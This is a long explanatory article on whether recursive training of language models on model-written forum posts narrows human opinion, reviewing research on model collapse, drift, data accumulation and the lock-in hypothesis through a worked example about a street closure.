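# Does training on model-written discussion narrow the range of human opinion?

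## From forum post to training set and back to readers

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers build one by training it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, including articles, manuals, encyclopedias, and many conversations on forums and social media. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, some people have used them to write or revise posts in those conversations. Developers collect these posts along with other text to train later models, which other people consult before writing posts of their own.

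Researchers call this a feedback loop, and they disagree about what it does to the variety of human opinion. Part of the disagreement is over evidence. Part of it comes from using one word, "narrowing", for several different changes. The loop has four links:

1. A model writes or edits a comment.
2. A developer collects the comment for training.
3. A later model learns from it.
4. People read or use that later model, and write again.

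### A comment about Mill Street

In an invented example, a town is arguing over whether to close Mill Street to cars, and a resident drafts a comment for the local forum: "Close Mill Street and my brother's hardware shop is finished. Nobody takes a bag of cement home on the bus." She worries that it sounds rude and asks a chatbot to improve it. The version she posts reads, "While a car-free Mill Street could bring real benefits, it's important to consider the impact on local businesses that depend on vehicle access."

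She still more or less opposes the closure, but the comment no longer mentions the brother or the cement, and it now includes a concession she never made. It counts as model-written discussion, meaning posts, comments and replies that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, whoever published them.

Requests like hers are common. In two-thirds of the writing tasks people give ChatGPT, they want it to modify, edit or translate their own text, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such editing changes the opinion a text expresses. They gave nine models human-written posts on contested topics, told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, and scored each post before and after editing on a scale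 from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edits shifted posts in consistent directions. Google's gemma-3-12b-it, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The main analysis kept only the edits that stayed on the author's side of the question, so these shifts are changes in how strongly a post argues, much like the softening on Mill Street.

Some model-written comments don't express anyone's sincere opinion. Brands now plant stealth marketing on the forum site Reddit in the hope that chatbots will pick it up and mention the brands, as Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes.

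The prevalence of model-written comments is harder to estimate. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found few such comments. In r/politics, the monthly share never rose above 1.28%. They looked only at long comments and counted only near-certain cases, so the true figure was probably higher. The data are also two years old.

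### How the comment gets collected

The Mill Street comment sits on a public page, and automated programs copy public pages in bulk. Common Crawl, an archive of such copies, is a standard source of training text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of its pages contained text that a model had generated or edited by August 2026. (That is a figure for web pages of every kind, shop fronts and company sites included, and says little about forum comments in particular.)

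Forums also sell their contents directly. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* announced access to a live feed of Reddit's posts, which the company said would help it to "display, train on, and otherwise use" them. OpenAI announced access to the same feed. The two licensing deals are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), and AI companies want new training data from them. Forums are valuable to these buyers because real people argue there, but editing posts with a chatbot erodes that quality.

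Collection does not guarantee use. Developers throw out much of what they gather, and the comment may go with it.

### What a model learns from it

If the comment survives, training software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works through them in order. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If the comment contains "it's important to consider", for example, "consider" becomes slightly more probable after "it's important to". A single comment has almost no effect, but ten thousand comments that share a phrase or an opinion change the model a good deal.

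The size of each adjustment depends on a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If 70 of every 100 comments on a question oppose a closure and 30 support it, the model with the lowest average penalty reproduces the 70/30 split. A model that always opposed the closure would have a much higher average penalty. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that next-token prediction inherently favours common patterns and smooths over outliers. That describes much of what models produce, but the penalty is lowest when the minority keeps its actual share, so the smoothing has to come from elsewhere. A model fits rare views badly because it has few examples of them, and chatbot makers often set their systems to prefer likelier words when generating text.

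Prediction training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Given the opening of a bad-tempered forum thread, it will produce more bad temper. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example answers, then have raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If raters like an even-handed paragraph about car-free streets, the assistant may give that paragraph every time, whatever split of opinion the base model had learned. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of how language shapes thought, cites evidence that this kind of tuning reduces the variety of concepts in a model's answers, and treats it as a separate process from the return of model output to training data. So a chatbot's narrow views are not, on their own, evidence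 that it was trained on narrow text.

When the training text includes the output of earlier models, and this goes on over several generations, the process is recursive training. The synthetic share is the fraction of a training set that models wrote. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, built a small version of the process:

- They took a base model and trained it further on 8,000 human posts, from Twitter or Reddit for example.
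- The model generated new posts, which went into a pool together with fresh human ones, 4,000 in all. At a synthetic share of one quarter, that means 1,000 model-written posts and 3,000 human posts.
- They then took a new base model, trained it on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool, and had it add a batch in its turn, for 20 generations.

Each generation starts from a new base model, so only the text can carry anything forward. Experiments like this gave rise to the worry about model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. The outcome depends a good deal on whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that their chain includes no people, so it covers the third link but not the fourth.

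### Back to the readers

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a tenth of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025, and that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Somebody in another town, facing a similar plan, asks the newer model what to think about car-free streets. He gets a courteous paragraph about benefits and vehicle access and posts a sentence from it on his own forum, so text from the model returns to the kind of site its training data came from.

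A comment can also reach readers without being used for training. The Mill Street neighbours read the edited comment on the forum the same evening. Chatbots search the web while answering, so they can pass the comment on to a stranger within days and use other model-written text in their answers without being retrained. *RAG Collapse* (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in reply to a set of test questions, and a detector classed 42.7% of them as AI-generated in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January.

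### Wording, models' views and people's views

Three different things might narrow as this goes on, and evidence about one of them often gets used to settle another.

Models' wording might narrow even if the opinions in their training data stay varied. A resident who wants a street kept open and an opponent who wants it closed could both run their drafts through the same chatbot. They could then post comments with the same rhythm and nearly identical wording, including "while" and "important to consider", and still disagree about the street.

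The views that models express might narrow. A model asked about Mill Street a hundred times could give a hundred differently worded answers that all recommend a trial closure at weekends. A count of distinct words would suggest variety, even though every answer expressed the same view.

People's own views might also narrow, which is what most of the worry is about. This doesn't follow from either of the other kinds of narrowing. The town could ignore the chatbot's weekend compromise and stay as divided as before. It could also drift towards the compromise while residents kept writing in their own styles.

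Sourati and colleagues similarly distinguish between variety in language, in perspective and in reasoning, though they think all three are declining together. That may be right, but each decline needs separate evidence.

### Range and average

The range of opinion is how many distinct views a group holds on a question and how evenly they are spread. The average view is something else, and the two can change independently. Tsirtsis and colleagues offer a formula that makes this easy to see. In the simplest form of their theory, an editing model turns an author's opinion *x* into

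*f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν*

where ν is the one opinion that the editing leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the author's own position survives.

Put two residents at 0.2 and 0.8 on the closure. Their average is 0.5 and the gap between them is 0.6. Let *m* be one half. If ν is 0.5, the edited comments land at 0.35 and 0.65: the average has not moved and the gap has halved. If ν is 0.7, they land at 0.45 and 0.75, so the average rises to 0.6 and the gap halves again. Now suppose instead that the editing simply adds 0.1 to everyone. The comments land at 0.3 and 0.9, the average is again 0.6, and the gap is untouched. A survey that reported only the average would miss the first change entirely and could not tell the other two apart. (A gap between two people is a crude stand-in for range, and researchers use better measures for whole groups.)

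The same thing happens in training experiments. When Kovač and colleagues ran their chain on tweets by US senators, extreme left and extreme right tweets became rarer over the generations, and neutral ones became more common. When both extremes become rarer, the average can stay almost the same.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) claims that models may move apart if people of different politics choose different models and each model learns from its own users' feedback. Each model could then express a narrower range of opinion while the models as a group became more varied.

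### Narrowing without retraining

It is tempting to treat retraining as the engine of the whole loop. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically why it need not be. In their model each author *i* has a preferred style *rᵢ*, and everyone uses the same language model, whose style *q* never changes. Each author gives weight λ to the model's style and 1 − λ to his or her own. With repeated use, the author's writing settles at

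*(1 − λ)rᵢ + λq*

The difference between two authors is *(1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)*, because *q* cancels. If λ is 0.6, using the model leaves only 40% of their original difference, even without retraining. Retraining the model on what the authors write moves *q* to a weighted average of their preferred styles, which shifts the average of what they write. But if everyone conforms to the same degree, retraining leaves the differences between authors unchanged.

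This result is about style, and Thejaswi and colleagues explicitly exclude opinions from it. It would apply to opinions only if people yield to a model's views as they yield to its phrasing in the equations, and they assumed λ rather than measuring it. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with an editing model that stayed fixed throughout. The average opinion on abortion shifted in the direction of the model's bias. Because users kept responding to each other's edited posts, the shift in some settings was up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits. This shift in the average doesn't show whether the range of opinions narrowed.

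### Three positions

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that the loop narrows opinion. Models absorb people's beliefs, return them with added confidence and absorb them again, until the population reaches lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs is dominant and hard to dislodge. Others attribute the narrowing of models to post-training rather than retraining, because new text is mostly added to existing human text. Still others think people's opinions will withstand whatever models produce, or that some of the agreement would be welcome, as when shared conventions make writing easier to follow.

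These positions are more compatible than they seem. Someone who thinks retraining is harmless can still expect a chatbot narrowed by post-training to make its users' opinions more alike, and someone who worries that models will become less varied may think the people of Mill Street will keep disagreeing anyway.

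## The case that the loop narrows opinion

The argument that the loop narrows opinion was at first about models alone. That version assumes only that models learn from a limited sample of what earlier models wrote, and it does not require bias or persuasion. Later versions, which include the people who use the models, reach more alarming conclusions but rest on more assumptions.

### How a rare view disappears

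Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first circulated the best-known version of the argument in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They divide model collapse into two stages. In the early stage, a model loses the rare items in the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample, which is enough to cause collapse on its own. Other errors also contribute, such as networks that can't represent the data exactly and training that doesn't find the best fit.

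Suppose 2% of the residents in the Mill Street dispute think the street should close only on market days. A model learns the town's spread of views perfectly and writes 100 posts, each drawn independently from that spread. The chance that none of them expresses the market-day view is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The next model trains only on those 100 posts. If the view is missing, that model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back. If the view is present, it can still be lost in the next batch.

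These risks accumulate over generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how quickly an item disappears from such a chain. The chance that it has gone is roughly *e^(−cg)*, where *c* is the number of copies at the start and *g* falls from 1 in the first generation to about 0.09 in the twentieth. The market-day view starts with two copies, so it has about a four in five chance of disappearing by the twentieth generation.

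This process isn't biased against the view. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that, for a simple model that only counts words, retraining is identical to Wright-Fisher drift in population genetics, where each generation is a random sample of the last. A rare item's expected share stays the same, but it is the most likely to be lost by chance. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chance of a view ending up as the only one left equals its starting share. If a hundred towns like this one each had a separate chain of models, the market-day view would eventually vanish from about 98 and take over in about two. Its average share across the towns would stay about the same, but each town would be left with a single view.

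Seddik and colleagues also calculate how fast variety is lost. Variety here is the chance that two posts drawn at random from a batch of *n* disagree, with the first post put back before the second is drawn. One time in *n*, both draws pick the same post, so there is no disagreement. Otherwise the two posts are separate samples from the previous model, and they disagree as often as any two views drawn from that model. The expected variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* in each generation. With 100 posts per batch, 0.99²⁰ of it, or about 82%, is left after 20 generations. In a town split 70/30, the chance of disagreement would fall from 42% to about 34%.

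Complete agreement takes much longer. Seddik and colleagues prove a lower bound that works out to 84 generations on average for the same split and batch size. A developer releasing two models a year would need more than forty years to get there.

Larger batches lose variety much more slowly. In a batch of 10,000 posts, the market-day view would start with 200 copies, and the chance of losing it within 20 generations would be less than one in ten million. Variety would fall by 0.2% over the same period. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large, at least in simple models like these.

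Someone who worries about drift can answer that *n* should be the number of posts on one question, since even a huge training set may hold very few of those. Seddik and colleagues make a similar point about words. Most contexts appear only a few times in a language model's training data, so the model could lose variety in any one of them fairly quickly. If so, drift is a real threat to the range of views about Mill Street, but a negligible one for abortion, on which people have written millions of posts.

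Trained neural networks also depart from the drift formulas. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that drift alone predicted, to within three percentage points, the share of rare words that survived in chains of word-counting models trained on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. A neural network lost more rare words than drift predicted at the first copy and fewer after that. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that some small networks collapse more slowly than drift predicts because they give a little probability to items they have never seen. This means a lost view can return, but the networks can also produce items that were never in the original data.

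### When models favour the likely answer

Drift leaves a view's expected share alone, and large samples protect against it. Neither holds once models favour likely answers.

Developers can set a model's temperature, a number that controls how strongly it favours probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.8, the software raises each probability to the power of 1.25 and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, as a simplification, that this applied to whole views. If the market-day view faced a single majority view, its share would fall from 2% to under 0.8% in one generation, and the chance that none of 100 posts expressed it would rise from 13% to 46%. In a town split 70/30, the minority's share would fall to 26% after one generation, 7% after five and less than 0.1% after ten. Larger batches would not prevent this decline, even with a billion posts in each.

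Some preference of this kind seems to be normal. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier research that found a model's output is less varied than its training data even before any retraining on that output.

The well-known experiment by Shumailov and colleagues had a preference for likely text built in. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, and had it continue each passage of 64 tokens with another 64. They then trained a second model on the continuations, and so on for nine generations. The preference came from beam search, the method they used to generate the text, which keeps track of the five most probable continuations at each step. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation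 model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

That failure is severe, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of beam search. It also concerns encyclopedia articles rather than discussion. A model that has stopped making sense has lost more than its range of opinion, and nobody would ask it for advice.

### A little fresh text

The calculations so far assume that each model trains only on the previous model's output. Seddik and colleagues call this a worst case that is unlikely in practice. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

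The same thing happens in the Mill Street example. Suppose that in each generation, residents write ten of every 100 posts and still hold the original spread of views, while the latest model writes the other 90. If drift is the only force, variety settles at about 95% of its starting level. A view that drops out of one batch can return in the next through residents' posts.

Shumailov doesn't expect a disaster for ordinary users. He told Science News in *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* that companies selling AI tools watch their data closely, so they would probably notice a problem early and fix it. He thought people building models on a smaller scale had more reason to worry. Critics of the collapse argument go further and point out that developers usually add new text to the old instead of replacing it.

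But fresh posts protect variety only if the people who write them still differ and say so. A resident who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph adds nothing new, and neither does one who read the paragraph last week and now believes it. The rest of the case is about why people might do either.

### When the cheap version is good enough

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated 25 people who repeatedly decide whether to learn something by traditional means, learn it through AI, or not learn it at all. Traditional means, such as reading a whole book or searching an archive, give a random draw from the full range of knowledge, which Peterson represents as a bell-shaped curve with long tails. The AI gives a draw from the same curve with both tails cut off, at a lower price. By default, the cuts fall 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the middle, which removes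 more than 40% of the curve.

Each thing a person learns is a draw that goes into a common pool, and the 100 most recent draws determine public knowledge. People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the truth. If everyone draws from the middle of the distribution, knowledge from the tails becomes more valuable, and some people will pay extra for it. But people notice this late, because they judge each source by what it earned in earlier rounds.

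Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two curves are identical, to 1, where they don't overlap. The gap ended at 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 with a 20% discount, and 0.40 at half price. People who learned faster from past earnings could offset a bigger discount. The effect was minimal when the AI left out only what lay more than two standard deviations from the middle.

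The word "collapse" depends on one further assumption. In the default version a new generation arrives every ten rounds, takes current public knowledge to be everything there is to know, and samples from that narrower curve. When Peterson removed this turnover, the tails grew thinner but the loss didn't get progressively worse. So knowledge collapse, his term for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think worth looking for, requires people to forget that anything is missing. That could easily happen to a craft technique or a minor school of thought. It's harder to imagine in a political dispute, where opponents keep reminding each other that they exist. (Peterson suggests that turnover need not take decades. Someone might read an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI.)

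An economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues supports a similar worry for a different reason. People who work out an answer for themselves also add to shared knowledge, and an AI that supplies the answer removes their reason to make the effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of that model, stresses that shared knowledge collapses only if people sharply cut back their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs.

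### Trading fidelity for time

Peterson models learners who seek the truth. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) instead models users who already know what they want to express and want to spend less time expressing it.

Each user has a preferred output, such as an article with a particular political slant, which differs to some degree from the population's average preference. The AI has the distribution of preferences across the population but not this user's own preference, so by default it produces the average. She can make the effort to explain and correct until the output is closer to her position, or she can write the piece herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort. If she uses the AI, the expected result lies between her position and the average, as in the editing formula from Tsirtsis and colleagues. Here, though, she decides how close the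 output comes to her position, by choosing the level of effort that minimises the combined loss from the remaining mismatch and the effort itself.

In the setting that Castro and colleagues use for many of their simulations, about 61% of users make no effort and accept the average. Their formulas imply that a user one standard deviation from the average makes some effort and typically keeps half of that distance. A user two standard deviations out makes more effort and keeps a little under four-fifths. If writing alone takes little enough effort, the most unusual users do so and keep all of their distance from the average. The people who lose most of their own voice are moderately unusual, just close enough to the average to accept it. The resident with the brother in hardware may well be one of them.

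An AI trained on these outputs learns a narrower spread of preferences than people have, and its answers move closer to the middle, so users with unusual preferences need more effort to get an equally good match. Some give up, and the next AI learns a narrower spread still. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral", and UCLA Anderson Review's *AI from AI* presents it to general readers as a reason to make chatbots easier to steer. In Castro and colleagues' model, the narrowing comes entirely from sensible people saving time, because the AI makes no mistakes and loses no information through sampling.

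Whether the spiral ends in complete sameness depends on the most unusual people. If everyone has to use the AI and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's preferences are, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, some people always find it worth the effort to make themselves understood, so outputs never become identical in a finite time, though variety may still shrink towards zero. If people can write for themselves with a finite amount of effort, variety can't fall below a certain level. In the simulations, variety rises and falls. The AI becomes bland and the most unusual users leave, but then their own writing enters the training data, the AI improves and they come back.

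In the model, the variety that fresh human text preserves also depends on who wrote it. Ten human posts in every 100 were enough on Mill Street because they came from the whole town. Castro and colleagues added human text from selected parts of the population, starting from an output variance of 1. The variance fell to 0.57 with text from the 1% of people with the most extreme preferences, and to 0.05 with text from the 50% nearest the middle, which mostly repeated what the AI already produced. A developer could therefore include a lot of human writing and still lose most of the range if its filters removed the odd and extreme posts.

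Castro and colleagues model only changes in what people write. They hold people's preferences fixed and say that letting AI reshape those preferences could make matters worse.

### Evidence counted twice

The lock-in hypothesis adds the missing step. Qiu and colleagues describe a group of people and one AI that learn from each other about an unknown quantity, and they work out when the group settles on a wrong answer. Each round goes as follows:

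1. Every person makes a private observation of the quantity, which includes some random error.
2. Every person gives the AI an estimate, along with a degree of confidence in it.
3. The AI multiplies the confidence of each report by λ₁, its trust in people, combines the reports and tells everyone the result.
4. Every person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂, their trust in the AI, combines its answer with their own observations, and reports again in the next round.

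Qiu and colleagues put these levels of trust into a table, the trust matrix, with one row and one column for each participant. The AI's row has λ₁ in every person's column, and each person's row has λ₂ in the AI's column. The other entries are zero because people don't talk to each other in this example.

The problem starts in the fourth step, when people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already incorporates their own earlier reports. They count their evidence twice and report their inflated confidence to the AI, which includes it in later answers.

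In a group of *N* − 1 people and one AI, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies old confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if this product is 1 or less, and that the group certainly fails to reach the truth if it is greater than 1.

In a group of one AI and 100 people, if both levels of trust are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the threshold. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 trips the group gives an early piece of evidence about 45 times its original weight. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they can't offset old errors that compound. If both are 0.09, the product is 0.81, and after 20 trips the recycled evidence falls to about 1.5% of its original weight.

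Trust of 0.11 sounds very low, and Qiu and colleagues call the condition "relatively weak". It looks easy to meet because confidence adds up over a hundred people. But they also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI gave the whole crowd only as much weight as one person, so that λ₁ was 1/100. The product would then equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves. Some people might, but that is a much stronger condition. Which condition is closer to reality depends on how real systems weigh their users, which the theorem doesn't cover.

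The result also concerns error more than variety. Everyone in the model observes the same quantity, so they end up agreeing below the threshold too, but on the right answer. The model suits factual questions, such as how many shoppers arrive by car. Whether Mill Street ought to close has no true answer that private observations could lead people to, so Qiu and colleagues used a simulation in ordinary language to cover disputes of that kind.

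### A hundred agents and one authority

The researchers created 100 agents, each played by the small model GPT-4.1-nano, and gave them opinions on four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to change their minds. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In every round, another copy of GPT-4.1-nano, acting as an authority, read all the agents' statements and issued a combined one. The agents, which treated it as an expert, then revised their opinions according to a level of trust that the researchers had assigned.

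A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme stances. On each of the four topics, the agents converged near either 0.1 or 0.9. They started out split into two camps on Ginsburg, with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. Some agents switched sides, while others replaced a blunt claim with a hedged one. Across eight runs, the agents tended to finish near an extreme.

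This is more worrying than drift towards a bland middle, since a divided group came to agree on a position that many of its members had rejected. Still, the agents were told to consult the authority and had no other source. They also ran on the same model as the authority, so they may have agreed as much because of that model's tendencies as because of the loop. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people acquire beliefs in more complicated ways. They want simulations in which agents also encounter new evidence, because beliefs are locked in only if evidence fails to change them. They also name factors that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from human opinion, but do not establish how strong these are. Their only evidence for lock-in is this simulation, the theorem and an analysis of real chats.

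Reliance on a single model matters as well. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and retrained them on their own output ten times. Spreading the data over more models improved long-run performance, while concentrating it sped up collapse. They measured model performance, which is only indirectly related to opinion, but the result suggests that a town whose residents consulted several models would be less prone to narrowing.

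Different brands of chatbot may not be independent authorities, however. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* reviews research showing that models trained on each other's output grow more alike. A forum post written with one company's model can end up in any company's training data. Qiu and colleagues don't expect much from chatbots tailored to each user, either. They think this would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. It would probably make individuals more stubborn, but it could leave the population as a whole quite varied.

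### Where the centre lies

Most of these models treat the centre as the population's average opinion. Sourati and colleagues, who state the worry most broadly in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argue that language models have a different centre. Because the training data over-represents some groups, their output leans towards views typical of wealthy, educated people in English-speaking and other Western countries. Readers everywhere then see those views presented as ordinary and reasonable, which creates "an illusion of consensus". On this account, the loop narrows opinion towards those views, and the groups under-represented in the training data lose the most.

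Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, described the same risk to Science News. She said that people from minority groups may express things differently, and that text like theirs will appear less and less. Random drift alone would sometimes favour a minority by luck, but a bias in the same direction in every generation would not.

Sourati and colleagues think the harm would go beyond unfairness, because a society that thought more uniformly might also think less well. They cite research in which groups of people who reason in different ways solved problems better than groups of the most able individuals.

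Their evidence covers one link of the loop at a time. In one experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their own opinions towards it. In another, a model answered the same questionnaires a thousand times, and its answers varied much less than people's did. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but both would also hold even if no model were ever trained on another model's output. Sourati and colleagues say the field lacks studies that follow people over long periods and test whether the changes can be reversed. Qiu and colleagues propose starting with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users, so that researchers can compare how beliefs develop with and without the alterations.

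## The case that retraining is not what narrows models

In the main version of the best-known collapse experiment, by Shumailov and colleagues, every model after the first learned only from its predecessor's output. Developers don't build training sets that way. People who doubt that retraining narrows models argue that real training sets keep their old human text and add new text to it, which stops errors from piling up. They also argue that models become narrow for reasons unrelated to forum posts coming back as training data.

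### Keeping the old text

When retraining a model, a developer can either replace the old training set with the latest model's output or add the output to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and found that error grows without limit when the data is replaced but stays below a fixed bound when it accumulates.

Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model learns how strongly each of several inputs affects an outcome. The reasoning is easier to follow with a single number. Suppose a model estimates the town's average support for closing Mill Street, on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging 100 residents' answers. Those residents are only part of the town, so the estimate misses the true average by a small random error, *e₁*. The model then writes 100 answers scattered around its estimate, and their average misses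 that estimate by a new error, *e₂*.

Under replacement, the next model trains only on the new answers, so its error is *e₁ + e₂*. After *n* generations, the error is the sum of *n* such terms. Since the terms are independent and equally large on average, the expected squared error is *n* times the first model's.

Under accumulation, the second model averages both batches. The residents' answers are off by *e₁* and the model's answers by *e₁ + e₂*, so the second model is off by *e₁ + e₂/2*. The next batch makes up only a third of the pool, so its new error counts for a third, and so on:

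*e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n*

Squaring turns the fractions into 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the sum of these never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the full regression, the first model's expected squared error is *σ²d/(T − d − 1)*, where *d* is the number of inputs, *T* the number of data points in each batch and *σ²* the variance of the noise. The multiples are the same as in the simple example:

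| Generation | Replacement | Replacement, with ever larger batches | Accumulation | Human share under accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 1% |

The middle column shows that more data alone does not explain why accumulation works. If the latest model writes a training set as large as the accumulated one, error grows more slowly but still has no limit. Keeping the old text limits the error because it holds later models near the original answer, even though nobody in this example writes anything new after the first batch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their setting pessimistic because it assumes that models' output goes onto the web unchecked and then straight into the next training set.

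They also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size for the next generation. Under replacement, the models got steadily worse at predicting the real stories, and by the tenth generation one of them was writing sentences like "It was other." Under accumulation, their predictions stayed as good or improved, even at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours likely words. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment began with model-written text. It also contained no disagreements that later models could lose.

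Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, have a result about variety itself. They consider a chain of models that each fit a bell-shaped curve to *n* samples per generation. Under replacement, the curve's variance shrinks to zero. Under accumulation, it settles on average at this fraction of the original:

*sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)*

That is 84% with 10 samples per generation and 98.4% with 100. The same formula applies to the chance that two Mill Street posts disagree, if drift is the only force. Generation *i* multiplies that chance by 1 − 1/(*ni*²) under accumulation and by 1 − 1/*n* under replacement. With 100 posts per batch, replacement leaves 82% of the variety after 20 generations and eventually none, while accumulation keeps more than 98% indefinitely. Under accumulation, the market-day view also can't vanish from the pool, because the residents' original posts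 are still there.

### When the training budget doesn't grow

Full accumulation requires a larger training set in every generation, which developers have managed so far. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But the supply of text may grow faster than the computing power available to train on it, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a compromise in which all the text stays in the pool but each new model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

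The old text gives less protection here. After nine batches of model-written posts, the Mill Street pool holds 1,000 posts, of which residents wrote 100. A sample of 100 contains about ten of those and has an 81% chance of missing both original posts for the market-day view, in which case the view depends on copies that models happened to make.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this in five settings, from fitting bell curves to training small language models on TinyStories. Error rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They describe the decline as "slow and gradual rather than explosive".

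Other work also supports qualified optimism. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in a network of models that train on each other's output, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its sources trace back only to stable data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that error under accumulation eventually rises towards a finite limit. But if the batches keep growing, accumulation has no extra benefit and error ends up higher than it started.

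Fresh human text slows change but may not stop it. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, eight small models trained for five generations on a shared pool of text, and their writing steadily lost common words such as "the" and "of". Models ended about 0.7 generations behind otherwise similar ones when human text filled a quarter of the pool, and 1.7 generations behind when it filled half. In both cases they were still changing in the same direction as the models without human text.

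Synthetic text can still harm a model when the original text is kept. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of original and synthetic examples. Adding about as many synthetic examples as originals improved the model when there were 1,024 originals or fewer. With more originals, synthetic examples almost always made it worse, and removing them all sometimes helped more than doubling the originals.

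### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the dispute over collapse comes from the word itself. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions:

- Three concern a model's average error on real data. Collapse can mean a severe rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit.
- Four concern what the model produces. Variety may shrink to nothing, whole groups of items may vanish or blur together, rare items may vanish, or the model may invent things with no basis in the original data.
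- One concerns the value of data, and counts it as collapse if a larger training set helps less than it should.

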